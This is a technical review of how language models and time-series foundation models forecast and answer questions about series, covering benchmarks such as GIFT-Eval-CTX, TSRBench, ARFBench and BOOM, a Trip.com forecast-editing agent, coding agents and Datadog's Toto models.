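Roger and colleagues conclude that text contains repetition, trends and cycles, that a language model learns to track them, and that training on numbers mostly redirects this ability. They also used the Wikipedia curves to forecast 500 series. For each series, they found the curve that best matched the first half and used the curve's second half as the forecast. The average squared error was 16% lower than that of repeating the last value, a very weak baseline, but the method beat that baseline in only 37% of cases.

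Language pretraining thus seems to give a network a head start at forecasting, though it is less clear that the advantage lasts. Models can also forecast very well without it, since TimesFM-3 and Timestral reached the top of the forecasting benchmarks without any training on text.

### Current language models on past values alone

GPT-2 and T5 are much smaller than today's largest language models, so these results may not apply to those. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models from mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on 10,000 stretches of data from GIFT-Eval. Each model received the past values as text and had to return 30 to 900 future values as a list of numbers, without tools. In a second round, it also received a description of what was going to happen, which the benchmark calls "effects". The table gives each method's MASE relative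 to that of the seasonal naive forecast.

| Method | Input | Short horizons | Medium | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | Past values | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.823 | 0.780 |
| Moirai-2 | Past values | 0.740 | 0.798 | 0.852 | 0.782 |
| Chronos-2 | Past values | 0.764 | 0.803 | 0.848 | 0.795 |
| Toto 2.0 | Past values | 0.765 | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.798 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Past values | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 | 0.953 |
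| Claude Opus 4.8 | Past values | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 | 1.109 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Past values and effects | 0.417 | 0.727 | 0.782 | 0.565 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Past values and effects | 0.538 | 1.077 | 1.147 | 0.781 |
| MoiraiAgent | Past values and effects | 0.398 | 0.623 | 0.603 | 0.497 |

Given only past values, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than all four time-series foundation models at every horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol was also 7.1% worse than the seasonal naive forecast at medium horizons and 4.9% worse at long horizons. Claude Opus 4.8 was 32.5% and 20.6% worse, respectively.

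At these horizons, GPT-5.6 Sol returned the right number of values in only about 40% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in about 2%, even though the prompt asked for the exact number more than once. Liu and colleagues cut off surplus values and padded lists that were too short, so some of the measured error has little to do with forecasting. At short horizons both models almost always returned the right number, but GPT-5.6 Sol's error was still 11–15% higher than that of the foundation models.

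The team ran leading foundation models on every candidate stretch of data and kept only the stretches where each model's average error was at least 10% of the range of the future values. The foundation models still came out ahead, even though the benchmark contains only series they forecast poorly. Their lead might well be larger on ordinary data.

### Descriptions written from the answers

The effects reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's overall error by 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.8's by 29.6%. But the effects contained much of the answer. AI agents wrote them after looking at the true future values, and programs then computed the exact figures from those values.

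Each description has two parts. The first covers the whole horizon and gives the direction and shape of the trend, the length of any cycle, and the exact lowest and highest values the series will reach. The second lists local events, such as spikes and changes of level, with the first step, last step and size of each. The agents looked for these events where the foundation models' average forecast had the largest errors.

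Suppose the shop's latency has recently ranged from 120 to 220 milliseconds, and a release 20 minutes from now will raise it to 210. The benchmark states levels on a scale where 0 is the lowest past value and 100 the highest:

level = 100 × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The new latency is therefore at level 90, and the description would state that an upward shift begins at step 120, lasts until step 359 and settles at that level. The prompt would add that every value will lie between, say, 140 and 230 milliseconds, and instruct the model to treat all this as reliable. A person could draw a decent forecast from this information with a ruler. A real release note, by contrast, might mention only that new checkout code goes live at 2 pm.

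Liu and colleagues state that they wanted to measure whether a model can turn correct information about the future into correct numbers, and that they left finding such information to human experts and other AI systems. The 40.7% therefore measures only that skill, not how much a language model would gain from reading news or release notes.

The gains were largest where the description revealed the most about the answer. For series with a lasting change of level, providing the local events cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error from 0.890 to 0.294. When the length or height of a cycle changed, which requires consistent adjustments across many repetitions, the error fell only from 0.975 to 0.914, and at long horizons it rose. The error fell by 51% within the stretches that the events covered and by 10% outside them. The 10% reduction is better evidence that the model understood the series, because no event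 described those stretches directly.

The language models had trouble even with this much help. Given the effects, Claude Opus 4.8 only matched TimesFM-3, which didn't have them. Its forecasts stayed within the stated range, allowing for a small tolerance, in 60% of cases, compared with 97% for GPT-5.6 Sol. No time-series foundation model received the effects, so the benchmark doesn't show how much a simple program could improve a numerical forecast by adjusting it to fit them.

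MoiraiAgent, which had the lowest error, comes close to such a program. Salesforce made both this system and the benchmark. In MoiraiAgent, GPT-5.6 Sol can use the foundation model Moirai-2 and run code. It first gets a forecast of the right length from Moirai-2, then writes code to shift, stretch or replace parts of it. The system's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol alone grew from 4.6% at short horizons to 22.9% at long ones. The edits can improve the MASE even when they are crude, with flat lines or straight ramps where the real series fluctuates.

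### An agent that edits airline forecasts

In practice, an agent can use only information available before the event. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. TimesFM forecasts daily ticket sales, and a language-model agent then revises the forecast to account for holidays and other events.

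The agent works on a table with columns for the date, past sales, the original forecast and the final forecast. It can change only the final forecast, and a program rejects any edit to past sales or the original forecast. The agent may multiply, raise, lower or cap the values over a range of dates, or replace the values for particular days. It must record its evidence and confidence for each edit, so that a planner can see why a number changed and undo the change.

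On 1 February 2026 the system forecast sales for the next 23 days, which included the Spring Festival holiday. TimesFM predicted 842 to 1,449 sales a day over the holiday, in the study's arbitrary units. The agent looked up the holiday's dates, which follow the lunar calendar, and found that sales in the same period of 2025 had ranged from 347 to 523. It replaced TimesFM's forecast for those days with the 2025 figures. The table compares the system's mean absolute errors with those of TimesFM alone and of Prophet, a statistical forecasting tool that also received the holiday dates.

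| Period | TimesFM | Prophet | TimesFM with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring Festival holiday, 9 days | 857 | 507 | 102 |
| Whole forecast, 23 days | 530 | 342 | 119 |
| Separate forecast of 126 days with four holidays | 260 | 183 | 186 |

The agent was far more accurate over the holiday. In the 126-day forecast, it had the lowest error in all four holiday periods. Over the whole 126 days, its mean absolute error was about the same as Prophet's, but its average percentage error was lower, at 18.9% compared with 27.3%. Percentage errors give more weight to days with low sales, such as the holidays.

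These case studies cover a single air route, and the comparison is a little unfair to TimesFM, which had no information about the holidays. A few lines of code that copied last year's holiday sales would probably have achieved much of the improvement. An agent should be more useful for events that nobody has written a rule for, such as a storm or a rival's price cut, but the case studies covered only public holidays.

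Liao and colleagues also tested whether the agent could learn from its mistakes by keeping notes on earlier forecasts. Its error was 176 with the notes and 172 without them in one week, and 60 with them and 93 without them in the next, but two weeks are too few to judge whether the notes help.

### Extrapolation and context

Training on text is a useful starting point for forecasting a series from its past values when there are few series to learn from, and it probably improves accuracy by a few per cent on data that keep shifting. Researchers disagree about whether it still helps when numerical series are plentiful. Riachi and colleagues found a lasting advantage, the Chronos team found none, and the leading forecasting models are trained without text. Larger language models may not forecast better either. Xu and colleagues report that larger models reason better about series on the benchmark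 TSRBench but do not reliably predict them better. An organization with a million metrics and only their past values has little reason to pay for a language model to forecast them.

Unlike numerical models, language models can read written context such as release notes. GIFT-Eval-CTX shows that a language model can use a precise and correct description of the future to make a much better forecast, and the Trip.com agent shows that it can find some of that information itself. How much this helps in ordinary use is still unknown, because it depends on how often and how precisely someone has written down what is about to happen. In both studies, the best results with context came from a system in which a numerical model made the initial forecast and a language model corrected it.

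## Can general models answer questions about a series?

Engineers looking into a fault often need answers more than forecasts. They want to know whether a pattern is abnormal, when it began, and whether errors rose before latency did. Chronos and TimesFM-3 can't take such questions as input, but general models can. Researchers usually test them with multiple-choice questions because the answers are easy to mark.

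### Early tests and blind guesses

Merrill, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first large tests in *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series*. They had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, write descriptions of thousands of situations that change over time, along with a program for each that generates a matching series. They used these to build three tasks: picking the situation most likely to have produced a series, answering questions about one or two series, and forecasting with the help of a written description.

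The team tested whether models could recognise where a series came from by giving them only the numbers and four possible descriptions. A strong daily cycle, for example, fits sunlight better than Nvidia's share price. GPT-4 chose correctly 33.5% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and showing it a plot hardly helped. Ten data scientists, who saw plots without axis labels, were right 66.1% of the time.

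The question-answering results looked much better at first. GPT-4 got 92.3% of the questions about a single series right, but it got 92.6% right when the team removed the series. GPT-4 had written the questions itself, and the correct option was usually the most plausible one. The team therefore had it write questions comparing two series and removed those that GPT-3.5 could answer without the data. GPT-4 then scored 52.7% with the series and 51.3% without them, while the data scientists scored 67.0%.

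Merrill and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was still recognising its own style of answer. They edited 144 of the questions so that one wrong option closely resembled the right one but had different numbers. GPT-4's score fell to 28.4%, again with or without the series, while people scored 61.7%. Written context also barely improved GPT-4's forecasts, though it has helped newer models much more.

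GPT-4 is several generations old, so its scores don't show how well current models would do. The test without the series is still worth repeating on current models, because a model's high score is little evidence that it can interpret the series if it can get the same score without it.

### Broader tests of newer models

*TSRBench* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models, mostly from 2025, on 4,125 problems from 14 fields. The problems cover 15 tasks, grouped into perception, reasoning, prediction and decision-making. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, had the highest overall accuracy, 55.6%, when given both the numbers and a plot. The table shows its accuracy on some of the tasks.

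| Task | Numbers | Plot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising patterns | 75.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% |
| Detecting anomalies | 61.2% | 69.8% | 61.2% |
| Finding the event that explains a change | 85.3% | 81.3% | 93.3% |
| Calculating from a series | 72.2% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Finding causes among several series | 55.3% | 37.0% | 50.3% |
| Choosing the right forecast | 37.8% | 38.8% | 37.8% |
| Choosing the best procedure | 32.0% | 30.0% | 34.3% |
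| All 15 tasks | 55.5% | 52.4% | 55.6% |

Like most of the models, GPT-5 was good at perception. Its results in reasoning and prediction were weaker overall and very uneven. It was excellent at matching a change to the event that caused it and answered 78.1% of questions about future events correctly, yet it usually failed to pick the correct continuation of a series. Qwen3-VL-8B, a far smaller vision-language model from Alibaba, did better on that task, with 50.7%.

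Plots helped GPT-5 with patterns and anomalies, and numbers helped it with calculations and causes. Overall scores were similar with the two formats, but Yu and colleagues found that many problems were solved only with plots and many others only with numbers. Giving GPT-5 both formats raised its score by only 0.1 points over numbers alone, when it should have helped much more. With both formats, the models mostly solved problems they could already solve with one.

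GPT-5 might have done better at a higher reasoning setting. Yu and colleagues ran it at a low one, and the smaller GPT-5-mini improved from 46.9% to 54.1% when they switched it to a high one. Results also depend on how the plots are drawn. A medium resolution worked best, because coarse images lost detail and very fine ones seemed to distract the models. *Twice Upon a Time* (2026), a later study of a model built on Qwen3-VL, re-ran several competing models with its own plotting program so that differences between plots wouldn't distort the comparison.

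In *MMTS-Bench* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting did much better, averaging 74% on 2,424 questions. It matched written descriptions to series with 99% accuracy and answered 72% of questions about real series correctly. It scored only 51% on artificial series, where the researchers knew every trend and cycle exactly.

Some of these artificial questions required a number, and the team accepted any answer within 10% of the true value. The models did far worse on local questions, which concerned one part of a series, than on global questions, which concerned the whole. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 13% of the local questions and 43% of the global ones right from the numbers alone. Adding a plot raised these scores to 31% and 56%. A model like this could correctly identify that the shop's latency peaks every afternoon but misjudge the height of Tuesday's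 spike.

Combining numbers and plots helped some models in this study more than it helped GPT-5 on TSRBench. On the real series, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 68% with numbers, 72% with plots and 76% with both. GPT-4.1 mini scored lower with both, so the benefit seems to depend on the model.

Yin and colleagues also repeated the check for blind guessing. When a language model wrote the questions about real series in one step, 57% could be guessed without the series, compared with 37.5% expected by chance. Writing the questions in stages cut this to 44%, and expert review cut it to 35%, slightly below chance, so the final questions do require the data.

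In *TimeSeriesExamAgent*, Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues (2026) used language models to write questions about specialised data. One model writes question templates as small programs, and others check them. The team produced 857 questions about heart recordings, hospital monitors, share prices and weather, and tested six models on them. GPT-5 had the highest average, 51.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 51.0% and GPT-4o 44.0%. GPT-5's scores ranged from 42.4% on the hospital monitors to 61.7% on share prices.

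GPT-5's averages of 51.5%, 55.6% and 74% on the three benchmarks reflect the difficulty of the questions as much as the model's ability. Gwiazda and colleagues, for example, discarded any template on which weaker models beat stronger ones, but kept templates that every model failed.

Newer models haven't always done much better. On the 16 multiple-choice tasks of TemporalBench, which include retail and hospital data, GPT-5.4 from 2026 averaged 38.5% and GPT-4.1 from 2025 averaged 36.9%, according to *TimeBraid* (2026).

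### Questions from real incidents

ARFBench, from Xie and colleagues, comes closest to the questions that engineers ask during an outage. It has 750 questions about 142 series from 63 incidents at Datadog in March 2025. A vision-language model drafted the answer options and a provisional answer to each question, using the engineers' chat discussions of the incident and the graphs they had shared. The researchers then checked every question by hand.

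The models under test receive the series and a short caption about what it measures, but not the discussion. The questions form three tiers:

- Tier I has 111 questions about whether a series contains an anomaly.
- Tier II has 306 questions about an anomaly's start, end, size or type, or which variates it affects.
- Tier III has 333 questions about two series, such as whether their anomalies are related and which came first.

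An engineer at the shop might ask a Tier I question about latency alone, then a Tier III question about whether the database's load rose before latency did. Tier II and III questions have five options each. The table shows accuracy for each tier, overall accuracy, and macro F1, which gives rare answers the same weight as common ones. The general models received plots except where noted.

| Who or what answered | Tier I | Tier II | Tier III | Overall | Macro F1 |
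|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observability experts | 89.3% | 67.7% | 71.4% | 72.7% | 64.6% |
| Other time-series researchers | 80.4% | 63.2% | 72.0% | 69.7% | 60.7% |
| Hybrid of Toto and Qwen3-VL | 84.7% | 55.6% | 64.6% | 63.9% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5 | 82.0% | 55.9% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.1% | 54.2% | 61.3% | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.9% | 51.0% | 56.5% | 58.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5, numbers as text | 82.6% | 45.2% | 57.9% | 56.4% | 43.9% |
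| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.3% | 52.3% | 45.9% | 54.8% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 49.0% | 34.8% | 47.2% | 42.4% |
| Always the commonest answer | 84.7% | 30.1% | 45.6% | 45.1% | 17.3% |
| Random choice | 50.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 24.5% | 22.5% |

The general models in the table date from 2024 to early 2026. GPT-5 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, but the newer GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.

On Tier I, GPT-5 was less accurate than a rule that always says there is an anomaly. Engineers mostly share graphs when something looks wrong, so the correct answer is "yes" for 94 of the 111 questions, and the rule's accuracy is 84.7%. Because the rule never answers "no", its F1 is about 92% for "yes" and zero for "no", which gives a macro F1 of 45.9%. GPT-5's macro F1 was 66.9%, so it could tell the two cases apart to some extent. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the rule on both accuracy and macro F1.

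Tier II shows more clearly what the models missed. Datadog's *ARFBench Multimodal Time Series Reasoning Leaderboard* breaks the scores down by type of question. When asked which variates were behaving abnormally, GPT-5 was right 31.6% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 36.8%, and the experts scored 77.8%. GPT-5 scored 47.4% when it was given the numbers as text instead of a plot, perhaps because lines overlap in a crowded plot. The benchmark has only about 38 questions of this type, so these percentages are rough.

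GPT-5 was slightly better than the experts at judging the size of an anomaly, with 65.8% to their 60.5%, but it found the start time in 44.6% of cases, compared with 67.9% for the experts. GPT-5.4 nearly matched the experts on start time, with 63.6%, but was less accurate than GPT-5 on size. The improvement on start time may matter more than the overall score to an engineer who wants to compare the start of a fault with the time of a release.

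### Hiding the plot or the caption

Xie and colleagues repeated the test with parts of the input missing. Without the series, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 32.9%, below the 45.1% for always giving the most common answer. Unlike GPT-4 in the 2024 tests, GPT-5 was clearly using the data. The exception was Tier I, where it did as well without the series, scoring 82.9%, which is another reason to distrust accuracy on that tier.

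Without the caption describing what a series measured, GPT-5's score fell 6.4 points to 56.3%, a much smaller drop than when the series was removed. Context helps only if a model can connect it to the data, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose slightly without the caption, from 47.2% to 49.3%, though its macro F1 fell a little.

### How large the gap to people is

The human scores come from four Datadog researchers, two of them experts in observability. After a practice round, they answered a random sample of 188 questions, while the models answered all 750. The experts' 72.7% and GPT-5's 62.7% therefore come from different sets of questions.

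On the same 188 questions that the experts answered, GPT-5 got 58 wrong (69.1% accuracy) and the hybrid got 59 wrong (68.6%). GPT-5 was therefore less than four points behind the experts, rather than ten. With only two experts and 188 questions, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. People might also do better in their own work than in a long test. Xie and colleagues attribute some of the experts' mistakes to the tedious task and to plots they couldn't interact with.

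The experts and the models tended to miss different questions. Both experts were wrong on 23 questions, and GPT-5 got 11 of those right. At least one expert was right on 46 of the 58 questions that GPT-5 missed. The experts more often misread fine details or instructions, while the models' errors more often involved gaps in knowledge of the systems or inconsistent answers.

The paper therefore also reports a score for a "model-expert oracle", which counts a question as correct if either an expert or a model got it right. The oracle has an accuracy of 87.2% and a macro F1 of 82.8%. One part of the paper pairs the expert with the hybrid, and another pairs the expert with GPT-5.

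Either way, the calculation assumes a perfect judge who always recognises the right answer when the two disagree. With such a judge, almost any partner would look useful, and even random guesses would raise an expert's score from 72.7% to about 79%. A real engineer who disagreed with GPT-5 would have to work out who was right, and might sometimes give up a correct answer. The 87.2% is an upper limit for this kind of teamwork, and nobody in the study achieved it.

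### Joining a forecaster to a vision-language model

The hybrid in the table combines Toto with Qwen3-VL 32B, an open model from Alibaba. Toto summarises each whole variate as a vector, and a small trained network converts that vector into a form the language model can use. A long series therefore takes up no more of the language model's context than a short one. The language model also receives the plot and the caption.

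Xie and colleagues trained the hybrid in three stages. The first used 12,000 artificial examples, made by inserting anomalies into random noise. The second used a few hundred examples based on real incidents that aren't in the benchmark. The third used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for each correct answer.

Qwen3-VL 32B scored 52.8% without any of this training and 56.9% with reinforcement learning alone. The hybrid, which used both plots and Toto's summaries, scored highest at 63.9%. A Qwen model that had Toto attached but couldn't see plots scored only 48.8%.

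The hybrid's lead of 1.2 points over GPT-5 is well within the margin of error, and its macro F1 was three points lower. It tended to miss some of the rarer answers. Its accuracy at finding when an anomaly started was 26.8%, below the untrained Qwen model's 33.9%. Compressing a whole series into one vector may lose information about timing, although the hybrid was slightly better than Qwen at finding when anomalies ended.

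The result is still impressive for an open model trained on so few real examples. But Datadog built both the hybrid and the benchmark, and it made the real training examples the same way as the test questions, so the hybrid may have learned the style of the test as well as how to read metrics.

Gwiazda and colleagues measured how much practice with the question format can raise scores. They trained a small Qwen model on 2,000 questions about heart recordings, and its accuracy on recordings from another source rose from 21.8% to 47.0%. Training it instead on questions about finance and weather raised accuracy to 39.7%, so about 70% of the improvement came from practice with the format. Xie and colleagues' comparison with Qwen3-VL after reinforcement learning partly controls for this effect, because that model had practised on the same kind of question.

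### General models retrained to read series

Earlier attempts to give language models a separate input for series had mixed results. ChatTS, which adds such an input to a Qwen model, scored 31.1% on ARFBench. A small model called OpenTSLM scored 0.8%, so far below random guessing that it must rarely have given a valid answer. On MMTS-Bench, ChatTS averaged 49%, six points lower than the ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

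Yin and colleagues retrained smaller versions of ChatTS to find out why. Changing the design or depth of the part that reads the series made little difference, and the size of the language model mattered much more. Including a short list of facts about the series, such as its length, minimum and maximum, raised how often the model matched a description to the right series from 24% to 59%.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLaTiSA*, adapted an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to take two images of each series. One shows a plot, and the other shows a table of every value and its position. They trained the model on artificial and real series, first to read off values, then to recognise patterns, and finally to interpret series in context.

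LLaTiSA found the positions of both the highest and lowest values in 86.8% of cases, compared with 54.2% for GPT-4o with its best form of input. A Qwen model that the team trained on series written as text scored 65.2% when given only the values and 87.6%, about the same as LLaTiSA, when the text also gave each value's position. The plot that LLaTiSA receives mattered more for recognising local patterns, where LLaTiSA scored 75.6% and the Qwen model trained with positions scored 39.0%.

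On 100 of Merrill and colleagues' questions about two series, LLaTiSA scored 67%, while GPT-4o's best result was 49%. The data scientists in the 2024 study had also scored 67%, though on a different sample. These results show how much a small model can gain from suitable images and training, but GPT-4o was the only leading commercial model in the comparison, so LLaTiSA might not beat current general models.

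Specialised training data still mattered in medicine. After further training on 30,000 examples, LLaTiSA correctly diagnosed 62.2% of heart recordings from an unfamiliar source. GEM, a model trained for this task on about 1.2 million examples, reached 73.5%.

### Letting the model write code

A language model can write a program to calculate the exact size of a spike instead of estimating it. ARFBench doesn't test this, because models get a single turn to answer. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compared three arrangements. In the first, a model received the numbers as text and had to answer directly. In the second, it could examine the data only by writing Python code, reading the results and writing more code if necessary. In the third, it had both the numbers and the code tool.

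The evaluation used two open models from 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. TimeSeriesExam has 746 questions about artificial series, and TSFU has 2,000 questions about features such as trends, cycles and outliers.

| Model and test | Numbers only | Code only | Numbers and code | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, TimeSeriesExam | 65.3% | 70.4% | 78.0% | 40.1% |
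| Qwen3-Next-80B, TimeSeriesExam | 63.5% | 56.4% | 68.1% | 40.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, TSFU | 55.6% | 63.0% | 65.6% | 29.3% |

Having both was best in every case. Code alone helped gpt-oss-120b by five to seven points but hurt Qwen3-Next-80B, which was worse at programming. Part of the benefit came from using fewer tokens. On TimeSeriesExam, gpt-oss-120b used 3.3 times as many tokens without code, and 26.8% of its answers were cut off at the token limit, compared with 4.2% with code alone.

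The two ways of reading a series also suited different questions. Code was better for questions that need a statistical test, such as whether a series' average and spread stay constant, where it scored 46.0% compared with 28.0% for direct reading. Direct reading was better for outliers (74.0% compared with 64.8%) and sudden structural changes (52.0% compared with 44.0%). Engineers look for both in monitoring data, so an agent that only computes statistics could miss something obvious. A model that had the numbers could also fall back on them when its code failed.

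Rechtorík and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b classify the mistakes in all the answers, after checking that its labels matched their own about 90% of the time. Models without code chose an unsuitable general strategy in 33% of their answers, compared with about 10% for the coding agents. The coding agents' mistakes were subtler. In 24% of answers with code alone and 19% with both, they chose a sensible kind of analysis but applied the wrong method or an arbitrary threshold.

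In one example, an agent had to say how the period of a square wave changed. It measured the period by counting how often the values changed sign. Halfway through, the series stopped crossing zero, and the agent concluded that the wave had ended. A plot would probably have revealed the mistake, but the study didn't include plots. In another case, an agent couldn't get its code to run, so it assumed that two series were positively correlated and gave that as its answer.

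The model's choice of calculation seems to matter more than having some statistics available. Yu and colleagues added a long list of precomputed features, including trends, change points and outliers, to the problems in TSRBench. GPT-5's overall accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, although it gained 14 points on questions that required applying stated rules to a series.

Newer agents also have trouble getting correct numbers from working code. *TimeSage-MT* (2026) tested models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, on analyses that take several rounds of conversation. The models scored 72 to 79 for code correctness but only 15 to 18 for numerical accuracy, and the best overall score was 40.5. An engineer who checked only that an agent's code ran without errors would miss most of these mistakes.

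## Does monitoring data need a model of its own?

An organisation with a million metrics will usually forecast them with a numerical model, because language models are slower, costlier and less accurate at it. It can choose a general model, such as TimesFM-3 or Timestral, or one trained on monitoring data. Datadog argues for specialised training, claiming that monitoring series differ from the energy, retail and weather series in public datasets, and that training on monitoring series improves forecasts of them. Even if both claims are true, monitoring may not need its own model. General models might improve enough to match specialised ones, or the specialised model might have learned patterns specific to one company's systems.

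### How monitoring series differ

Cohen and colleagues compared BOOM, their collection of Datadog's metrics, with GIFT-Eval.

| | BOOM | GIFT-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 2,807 | 144,246 |
| Variates in total | 32,887 | 147,688 |
| Readings in total | 350 million | 158 million |
| Time between readings | 10 seconds to 1 day | 10 seconds to 1 year |
| Median length in readings | 13,631 | 1,043 |
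| Most variates in one series | 100 | 21 |

BOOM's series are about 13 times as long as GIFT-Eval's, since a metric recorded every few seconds or minutes soon has thousands of readings. They also have more variates, about 12 on average compared with one in GIFT-Eval. The paper gives a median of 60 variates per series, but that would require at least 84,000 variates in total, more than BOOM has. The figure is probably the number of variates in the series that a typical variate belongs to.

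Each series is the result of a query to Datadog's monitoring system. For example, one query counts failed requests by error type, so each type becomes a variate. About 66% of the series are gauges, such as memory in use, and 27% are rates, such as requests per second. Only 0.3% concern security.

The team also calculated six statistics for every variate in BOOM, GIFT-Eval and an older collection of six datasets.

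| Statistic | What it measures | What the team found in BOOM |
|---|---|---|
| First-lag autocorrelation | How closely each reading follows the one before | More very low values, a sign of noise |
| Spectral entropy | How irregular a series is, judged by its mix of frequencies | Higher on average |
| KPSS | How far a series strays from a steady level or trend | Larger values |
| Flat spots | The longest unchanged stretch, as a share of the series | Longer stretches |
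| Skew | How lopsided the values are | More extreme values |
| ARCH-LM | Whether calm and volatile periods alternate | Two groups, one of them near zero |

The shop's error count, which has long runs of zeros, and its skewed latency would fit this description. The ARCH-LM result is harder to interpret, because Cohen and colleagues treat low values as a sign of changing volatility, while in the standard form of the test high values indicate it. When they reduced the statistics to two dimensions and plotted them, BOOM's series were clearly separate from the others.

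This is good evidence that Datadog's metrics are unusual. It doesn't show that a model has to train on metrics to forecast them, because artificial training data can also contain flat spots and sudden jumps.

BOOM also leaves out some of the most important events in monitoring. The team removed any variate that stayed constant through the history and then changed scale abnormally in the test period, because no model could have forecast the change. If the shop's error count stayed at zero until an outage and then jumped to 500, BOOM would exclude it. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how well models forecast systems in normal operation.

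### Toto's design

The first version of Toto, released in 2025, has 151 million parameters and 12 transformer layers. The first 11 layers apply attention across time, and the last applies it across variates. Cohen and colleagues chose this ratio with an automatic search. They had found in earlier work that a metric's own past often matters more than its relations with other metrics.

Splitting attention this way saves a lot of computation. Suppose Toto's input has 32 variates of 4,096 readings each. Each patch holds 64 readings, so there are 64 patches per variate and 2,048 in all. Full attention, which compares every patch with every other, would take 2,048², or about 4.2 million, comparisons per layer. A layer that compares patches only along time needs 32 × 64², or about 131,000, and one that compares them only across variates needs 64 × 32², or about 66,000. Toto's 12 layers make about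 1.5 million comparisons in total, instead of 50 million with full attention.

Cohen and colleagues designed two other parts of Toto 1.0 specifically for monitoring data. The model recalculates its scaling for each patch from the readings up to that point, because a metric's typical level can change greatly within one history. Its forecast is a weighted mixture of 24 Student-t distributions, which resemble bell curves but give extreme values a higher probability.

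Toto 2.0 keeps the split attention and the running scale but drops the mixture, which made training unstable in larger models. It predicts quantiles instead, like most leading forecasting models. Chronos-2 already used the same arcsinh scaling, and TimesFM-3 also alternates attention over time and variates, as Jain and Sen describe. The specialised and general models now have much the same design, so Toto differs mainly in its training data.

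### Toto's training data

Cohen and colleagues trained Toto 1.0 on 2.36 trillion readings. About 43% came from Datadog's monitoring of its own systems, 33% were artificial, and the rest came from public collections. Raw metrics are often too sparse or noisy to be useful, so the researchers sampled queries that engineers had put on dashboards or used for alerts.

The three largest versions of Toto 2.0 trained on 5.04 trillion readings, 42.5% from Datadog and 57.5% artificial. Khwaja and colleagues also changed which Datadog metrics they used, reducing the share of readings taken every ten seconds from 78.5% to 47.1% and increasing the share taken at intervals of five minutes or more from 5% to 35%.

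Khwaja and colleagues chose this mix with the automatic search that dropped public data. Each trial trained a model with 10 million parameters and scored it on GIFT-Eval's validation set, which is separate from the test data. The search could have removed any source, but it kept a large share of monitoring data even though GIFT-Eval is a general benchmark. This suggests that metrics contain patterns useful in other fields. However, they don't report how other mixes scored, and when they later fine-tuned the largest model for GIFT-Eval, they used 45% public data.

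The search also makes the GIFT-Eval results weaker evidence of generalisation. Khwaja and colleagues stress that Toto 2.0 saw no public series in pretraining, but they chose its architecture, data mix and training settings based on scores on GIFT-Eval's validation data. The BOOM and TIME results don't have this weakness.

### Results on BOOM and general benchmarks

The table gives each model's average rank for probabilistic forecasts. Each benchmark ranks all its models by CRPS on each task and averages the ranks, so lower is better. The two columns can't be compared because GIFT-Eval ranks many more models.

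| Model | Parameters | BOOM | GIFT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toto 2.0 | 2.5 billion | 3.88 | 20.3 |
| Toto 2.0 | 1 billion | 3.96 | 21.1 |
| Toto 2.0 | 313 million | 4.26 | 21.4 |
| Toto 2.0 | 22 million | 5.53 | 26.8 |
| Toto 1.0 | 151 million | 6.94 | 35.1 |
| Chronos-2 | 120 million | 7.39 | 23.5 |

In June 2026, the largest Toto 2.0 came first on BOOM, GIFT-Eval and TIME. Its rank on TIME was 3.43, compared with 4.03 for Chronos-2. The smaller models are more informative about the value of monitoring data. Toto 1.0 and the 22-million-parameter Toto 2.0 both beat Chronos-2 on BOOM but lost to it on GIFT-Eval. Even the 4-million-parameter Toto 2.0, with a rank of 7.17, was slightly ahead of Chronos-2 on BOOM, so size can't explain Toto's advantage there.

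Researchers outside Datadog have since found the same pattern. In *A Verifier from the Past*, Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models on three benchmarks, with every model forecasting each variate separately. The table shows each model's MASE. The GIFT-Eval and BOOM figures are relative to the seasonal naive forecast, while those for fev-bench are plain averages.

| Model | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench | BOOM |
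|---|---|---|---|
| Toto 2.0, 313 million parameters | 0.703 | 1.665 | 0.585 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.697 | 1.619 | 0.642 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.704 | 1.633 | 0.655 |
| PatchTST-FM | 0.705 | 1.585 | 0.681 |

On GIFT-Eval the four models are almost level, and on fev-bench Toto is last. But on BOOM, Toto's error is 9% lower than that of the next best model, TiRex-2. The most likely explanation is that training on Datadog's metrics helps a model forecast Datadog's metrics. If the lead came from a better architecture or better artificial data, Toto should have had a similar lead on the other two benchmarks. Attention across variates can't explain the result either, because no model could use it in this test.

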